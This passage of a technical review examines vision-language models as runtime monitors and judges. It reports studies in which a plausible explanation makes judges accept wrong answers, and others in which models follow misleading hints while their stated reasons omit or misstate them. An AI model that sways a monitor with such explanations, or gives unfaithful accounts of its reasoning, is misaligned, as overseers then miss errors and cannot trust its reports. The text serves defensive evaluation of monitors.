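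VLMs made many of these errors after correctly recognizing what was in the image. When Chaudhary and colleagues tested recognition separately, VLMs identified tipped glasses, running children and covered sockets more than 92% of the time, but still gave the wrong safety answer in 22–28% of cases. An engineer therefore can't test a monitor only by checking whether it recognizes what is in an image.

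Testing one condition at a time isn't enough either. A barrier in cloudy weather caused failures 15.6 percentage points more often than expected if the two conditions acted independently. Adding a traffic cone to an obstruction lowered the failure rate from 39.7% to 5.7%, perhaps because the cone made the hazard more obvious.

### Specialised images and invented objects

A VLM's performance on everyday photographs poorly predicts its performance on images that need an expert. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla et al., 2026) contains 161 questions about images that biologists use at work, such as microscope pictures, plasmid maps and the bands on protein gels. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists checked them by answering independently. In August 2026, the best VLMs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered only 26.5% of the questions correctly. Claude Opus 5 reached 24.4%. Stronger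 models have come out since.

Every model's most common error was miscounting or a similar mistake of visual quantity, which accounted for 28–42% of failures. Invented findings accounted for at most 4.3% of failures (GPT-5.6 Sol, on about six of the 161 questions), and Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 had none. On these images, VLMs misread what was there much more often than they made something up. But the questions asked for short answers, and long descriptions give a model more opportunities to mention things that aren't in the image. Also, a language model sorted the errors into types, and some errors could fit more than one.

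In some misreadings, the model comes close to making up its answer. When asked which features on a plasmid map were at least 600 base pairs long, GLM-4.6V gave the typical length of one feature instead of measuring it on the map. The answer sounded like expert knowledge, which makes this kind of error hard to notice.

The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. At most 30% of the answers that a model rated as "high" or "very high" confidence were correct, so a threshold on stated confidence would let most of the errors through.

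Tools helped much more. When Lau and colleagues let the models write code to crop, enlarge and measure the images, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5 rose to 65.8%, though GLM-4.6V did slightly worse. With tools, Claude used 139 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. That may be acceptable for an engineer debugging a few hundred failures of a medical network, but hardly for a monitor that has to keep up with a camera.

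### Does the monitor fail on the same images as the network?

A monitor's average accuracy doesn't determine how many of the network's errors it can catch. Take 1,000 images, of which the target network misclassifies 100. Each of two monitors classifies the images itself and raises an alarm if its answer differs from the network's. Both are 90% accurate, and for simplicity, whenever a monitor and the network are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer:

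| | Monitor A right | Monitor A wrong | Monitor B right | Monitor B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 810 | 90 | 880 | 20 |
| Network wrong | 90 | 10 | 20 | 80 |

Monitor A catches 90 of the 100 errors, and monitor B catches only 20. Half of each monitor's alarms are correct, so neither accuracy nor precision would show that monitor B is nearly useless. Monitors should be judged by how often they are wrong when the network is wrong.

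The counts behind the earlier estimate of CLIP's value as a monitor also show how far its errors overlap with the ResNet18's. RIVAL10's test set has about 5,000 images:

| | CLIP right | CLIP wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 right | about 4,800 | about 42 |
| ResNet18 wrong | 145 | 18 |

CLIP was wrong on about 0.9% of the images that the ResNet18 got right and on 11% of those it got wrong. If the errors were independent, the two models would share about two errors instead of 18. Some images are probably hard for any model because the object is tiny or half hidden. CLIP still correctly classified 89% of the images that the ResNet18 got wrong, which is why it did well in that estimate.

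VLMs can share many errors with one another. Chaudhary and colleagues tested four other VLMs on the ten driving conditions that were worst for Gemini 3 Flash. These four failed 76–88% of the time, compared with 17–45% on random conditions. The overlap was much smaller indoors, where the other VLMs failed 8.5–30.5% of the time on the ten sets from Thompson sampling and at most 2.3% of the time on the ten from beam search.

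Part of the overlap may come from the rules that define the right answer. Sensible drivers could disagree about whether to slow down for a distant cone on a wet road. If the rule is debatable, several VLMs may break it in the same way without sharing a blind spot.

A VIALS question gives a clearer example, because a measurement established the correct answer. Ten VLMs had to rank samples by the amount of a protein they contained. Four gave the same wrong ranking, which tied two samples that differed by 5%. If one of the four had been checking another's answer, it would probably have confirmed the error.

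A VLM's blind spots matter most when the system it monitors is also a VLM, as in some newer cars and robots. A monitor from another company isn't necessarily independent, since many VLMs use similar encoders and learn from captions with the same omissions. A different kind of sensor may help more. A laser scanner, for example, doesn't depend on daylight.

Measuring the overlap requires many known errors. With 18 shared errors out of 163, the true rate is plausibly between about 7% and 17%. With two out of 20, the range would be about 3% to 30%, which is too wide to distinguish a good monitor from a mediocre one.

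## What sways a vision-language model's verdict?

A VLM can accept a wrong answer that it could reject from the image alone. A VLM judge usually receives text along with the image, such as the network's label or an argument for a failure description. This text can change the verdict even if it adds no information to the image.

### Same image, same answer, different explanation

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a benchmark called JUPE. Its main set has 180 questions about charts, medical images and pictures that tend to make VLMs hallucinate. GPT-5.4 mini answered each question once and got 96 wrong. A judge received the image, the question and the answer, and rated the answer "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" or "definitely correct". The first two ratings count as rejections.

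The researchers kept all of this fixed and varied only the explanation. A plain justification is a paragraph written afterwards to support the answer, while a reasoning trace is the text GPT-5.4 mini produced with the answer. The persuasive versions are traces rewritten with one of 41 techniques, such as compliments or threats. The two controls are empty phrases that would suit any question and a trace from a different question.

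With wrong answers as the failures and rejections as the alarms, each judge has a recall and a false alarm rate. The table shows the averages for 14 judges:

| Explanation | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive version | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Empty phrases | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Trace from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

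A plain justification lowered recall by almost a third. It also lowered the false alarm rate, so overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%.

The persuasive versions had no more effect than the plain justification. In the controls, empty phrases slightly increased rejections and a trace from another question increased them a lot, which suggests that the content matters. The judges became more lenient only when the text supported the answer they were judging.

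Even confident rejections often changed when a plausible explanation was added. A judge then accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" without one. Some of these reversals are ordinary instability, since adding the empty phrases also reversed 10% of these rejections.

The effect varied widely between models. The eight open models, from the InternVL3.5, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families, lost about 20 points of recall on average. Qwen3-VL-2B fell the most, from 66.7% to 27.1% with a plain justification. Four of the six proprietary models (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini) lost 4 to 13 points.

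### More lenient, but about as discerning

When recall and the false alarm rate fall together, a judge may have become worse at telling right from wrong, or it may just accept more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of correctness, which varies according to a normal distribution, and that the judge rejects any answer whose impression falls below a cut-off. Two numbers then describe the judge:

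discriminability d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion c = ½ × [z(recall) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and smaller shares give negative values. Discriminability is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong answers, and 0 means the judge can't tell them apart. The criterion is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative criterion means that the judge leans towards accepting. For the average rates in JUPE, the formulas give:

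| | z(recall) | z(false alarm rate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.192 | −0.729 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | −0.533 | −1.146 | 0.61 | −0.84 |

Cai and colleagues found that, averaged across judges, the criterion moved a long way towards acceptance (−0.39), while discriminability hardly changed (+0.04). The 95% interval for the change in discriminability runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so a moderate change in either direction is still possible.

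The judges weren't very discerning to begin with. Under the same assumptions, a d′ of 0.54 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.65.

In a system that rarely fails, this loss of recall could even look like an improvement. Suppose that one output in ten is wrong and that the judge has JUPE's average rates. Adding a plain justification to every output would then change the usual metrics as follows:

| | No explanation | Plain justification |
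|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 82% |
| Precision | 17% | 21% |
| Recall | 42% | 30% |

Accuracy and precision both go up because the judge raises fewer false alarms, even though it misses more of the failures.

A stricter cut-off, such as counting only "definitely correct" as acceptance, could undo some of the shift. But the judges gave that label to 41% of the wrong answers that came with a plain justification, so many errors would still get through.

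### Two judges that resisted

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers with an explanation than without one. With a plain justification, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall on the 96 wrong answers rose from 61.5% to 67.7% (six more rejected), and Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5% (ten more).

The reasons seem to differ by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter with any text, including the empty phrases, so the argument itself had little influence. Luna became better at telling right from wrong, but it also improved with the empty phrases, and Cai and colleagues don't explain why.

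Luna was less resistant on a second set of questions, about objects in everyday scenes, where its recall fell from 75.0% to 70.8% with a plain justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall stayed above 90%.

Answering the questions well doesn't protect a judge either. Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered 73.9% of the main questions by itself, the most of any judge, but it still lost recall. The researchers also wrote deliberately wrong answers to about 70 easy questions. On average, the judges could answer 93% of these questions themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when no explanation was given and about 77% when a persuasive one was included, so they accepted some answers that contradicted what they would have answered themselves.

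### What happens without the image

To find out how much the judges use the picture, Cai and colleagues replaced it with a blank one for 11 of them:

| Image | Explanation | Recall | False alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | None | 42.6% | 25.9% | 16.7 points |
| Blank | None | 59.9% | 54.3% | 5.6 points |
| Real | Plain justification | 25.7% | 12.8% | 12.9 points |
| Blank | Plain justification | 37.1% | 29.6% | 7.5 points |

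The real image clearly helped, since the difference between the two rates was larger with it. But with a blank image and a plain justification, the judges still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, with nothing to check those answers against. The test forced them to choose one of the four verdicts, so they couldn't report that the image was missing. A runtime monitor should have that option, because cameras sometimes fail.

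Marking the image can make a judge more lenient too. On the questions about everyday objects, average recall for 12 judges was 73.0% without a justification and 57.5% with a plain one. It fell to 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named. Object detectors output labeled boxes, so an engineer who draws those boxes on the image before asking a VLM to check them may make errors harder to catch, though the study didn't test boxes without a justification.

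### Instructions that were meant to help

The researchers tried adding one sentence to the judge's instructions. The table shows the averages for ten judges that received persuasive explanations:

| Added instruction | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
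| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |
| *No explanation shown* | *40.2%* | *22.5%* |

Warnings had almost no effect. Asking the model to be cautious worked best of the instructions, but it seems mainly to have moved the criterion back. For Gemma 3-12B, it raised recall from 25.8% to 48.5% and the false alarm rate from 9.8% to 24.8%. Leaving out the explanation restored far more recall than any instruction, but with twice as many false alarms.

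The instruction to work out an answer first may have had little chance to help, because the judges had to reply with a single letter and ran at the lowest available reasoning setting.

### How far these results apply

The low reasoning settings probably made all the judges look worse. The researchers had removed every question that GPT-5.4 got wrong when it could reason at length. With reasoning switched off, it answered only 58.9% of the remaining questions correctly. A judge that reasons at length might therefore reject many more wrong answers, but a runtime monitor often doesn't have time for that.

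Reasoning may not remove the leniency, though. In a further test, explanations still raised six open models' ratings of wrong answers when the models wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Reasoning this way also made them rate wrong answers higher even without an explanation.

The study included no Claude models and none of the strongest models of late 2026, which may be harder to sway. It also tested short answers to questions about images, so applying its results to failure descriptions or a robot's behaviour is an extrapolation. That seems reasonable where the judge has no reference answer, as in JUPE and most runtime monitoring. The grader in *NEMO* has a reference answer, so a plausible but wrong explanation should sway it less.

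### Do a VLM's reasons match its decisions?

Asking a judge to explain its verdict so that people can check it can make the verdict less accurate. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) asked four VLMs to classify images using a few labelled examples and to explain the results in increasingly formal ways. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaMA 4 Scout. Their average accuracy fell from 93.8% without an explanation to 90.1% when they had to write their reasons as logical axioms.

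Most of that drop came from Qwen3-VL-8B, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. Asking for explanations in ordinary language barely reduced accuracy, so engineers have little reason to avoid it. But a model could give a false reason for a correct label. For example, one identified a flower correctly but gave the wrong number of petals.

Labels were more often correct when the explanation named features that separate the chosen class from the alternatives (a rank correlation of 0.30–0.35 for most formats). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because another model, GPT-5 mini, scored the explanations and had access to the chosen label. It may have given lower scores when it detected that the label was wrong. The study also measured only the quality of the explanations, and a good explanation may not have influenced the decision.

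Editing the image gives a more direct test. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* changes a feature that a VLM cited and asks the question again. In one example, a VLM cited strings when it identified a tennis racket. After the researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface, the VLM gave the same answer and still mentioned strings.

A VLM passes if its new answer fits the edited image and its new explanation no longer relies on the feature that changed. The answer may stay the same if other evidence still supports it. Across 300 questions, the six VLMs had these average scores, where 1 means that every response was consistent:

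| VLM | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.47 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.47 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.44 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 on driving scenes but 0.43 on questions about spatial relations. The language model that did the scoring matched the human verdict in 83 of the 88 cases where two annotators agreed. The choice of language model still matters, since Gemini's score fell to 0.54 when GPT-5.2 extracted the features and did the scoring.

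A VLM may fail this test because its stated reason didn't affect its answer, or because it missed the edit, as VLMs often do when an object looks unusual. Either way, the explanation isn't evidence of what is in the image. Passing the test doesn't prove that the stated reason caused the answer.

A VLM that mentions a misleading hint may still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) gave VLMs misleading hints about the colours of polygons. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered all 50 test questions correctly without a hint. When marks on the image pointed to a wrong answer, it chose that answer 44 times and mentioned the marks in only four of those cases. When the researchers added a written hint, it chose the wrong answer 49 times and mentioned at least one of the hints in 43 of those cases.

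Qwen3.5-9B was harder to mislead, but its explanations were no more useful for spotting the errors. When it received both hints, it mentioned at least one in all 48 of its test questions and followed them in half. The target network's prediction may affect a judge in the same way as a written hint. If the judge writes "the network classified this as a truck, and I agree", a reader can't tell whether it would have answered "truck" without seeing the prediction.

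### Is its stated confidence any better?

Engineers often ask a judge for a confidence score so that they can set a threshold. The score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers with a stated confidence of 80% are correct. The usual metric is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

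A low ECE doesn't guarantee that you can use the confidence score to find errors. Suppose a VLM answers 90% of colour questions and 50% of counting questions correctly, and always states 90% confidence for colours and 50% for counts. Its ECE is zero, but it gives every counting answer the same score, so no threshold can separate the correct counts from the wrong ones.

Something similar seems to happen in practice. *VL-Calibration* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a VLM to state separate confidences for its perception and its reasoning. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) report an ECE of only 0.081 for an eight-billion-parameter version. They then used mathematical problems with images to examine whether the confidence of a smaller version, and of its starting model, Qwen3-VL-4B, depends on each model's own reasoning.

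In about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-VL-4B, replacing the model's description of the image with a different one hardly changed its confidence. After calibration training, this share was 82–90%. Confidence fell a little as more of the model's reasoning was hidden, but rose again when all of it was hidden.

They also measured confidence before and after phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" and found no consistent drop. This is less worrying, because confidence can reasonably rise after a model corrects its own mistake.

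Poor image quality also makes VLMs' confidence less reliable. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes an earlier test of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images with noise, blur or compression. The models were overconfident throughout, and their calibration got worse as the damage increased. All three are far weaker than current models, and Yang and colleagues tested small ones, so the confidence of the best VLMs of late 2026 could be more informative. But VIALS tested newer models on biology questions, and its results give little reason to assume so.

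The probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers may be a better signal, as they were in the small comparison for GH-ESD, but some companies don't give users access to them.

### Checking a judge before relying on it

The simplest precaution is to get the verdict before showing the judge any explanation. The first request should contain only the image, the question and the answer. Reasons can be requested afterward. They may help a person investigate, but they shouldn't change the recorded verdict.

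For questions that the VLM can answer well, it may be better to hide the proposed answer too. On JUPE's easy questions, the judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers when shown no explanation, but they answered 93% of the questions correctly themselves. If they had answered without seeing the proposed answer, and a program had compared the two answers, it would have caught at least 93% of the wrong ones. On the main questions, the judges' own accuracy was only 52%, so the same method would also have flagged many correct answers. The two-stage driving monitor by Adejumo and colleagues uses a related idea, because its first stage isn't shown what the car did.

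An engineer should also test the judge on known errors, preferably real ones made by the target network. Invented errors can make a judge look too good. For example, without explanations, JUPE's judges caught twice as many deliberate errors on easy questions as natural errors made by GPT-5.4 mini. With 100 known errors, a measured recall of about 40% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. Judging the same cases with and without an explanation makes a shift easier to detect than using two separate samples.

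Results should include recall and the false alarm rate separately, because accuracy can hide a change in the judge's criterion for flagging an error. If both rates fall after a prompt change, calculating d′ and c shows whether the judge has become worse at telling errors from correct outputs or only has a higher threshold for flagging them.

Running the same cases with a blank image shows how much the verdicts depend on the picture. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops a finer version of this test for classifiers that use both images and text. The method edits the image and the text until the prediction changes, then restores one at a time to measure how much each contributed. On two datasets with planted shortcuts, it achieved AUCs of 0.987 and 1.000 at detecting predictions that relied on them. The paper doesn't test it on judges, but the same procedure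 could show whether an explanation influenced a particular verdict more than the image did.
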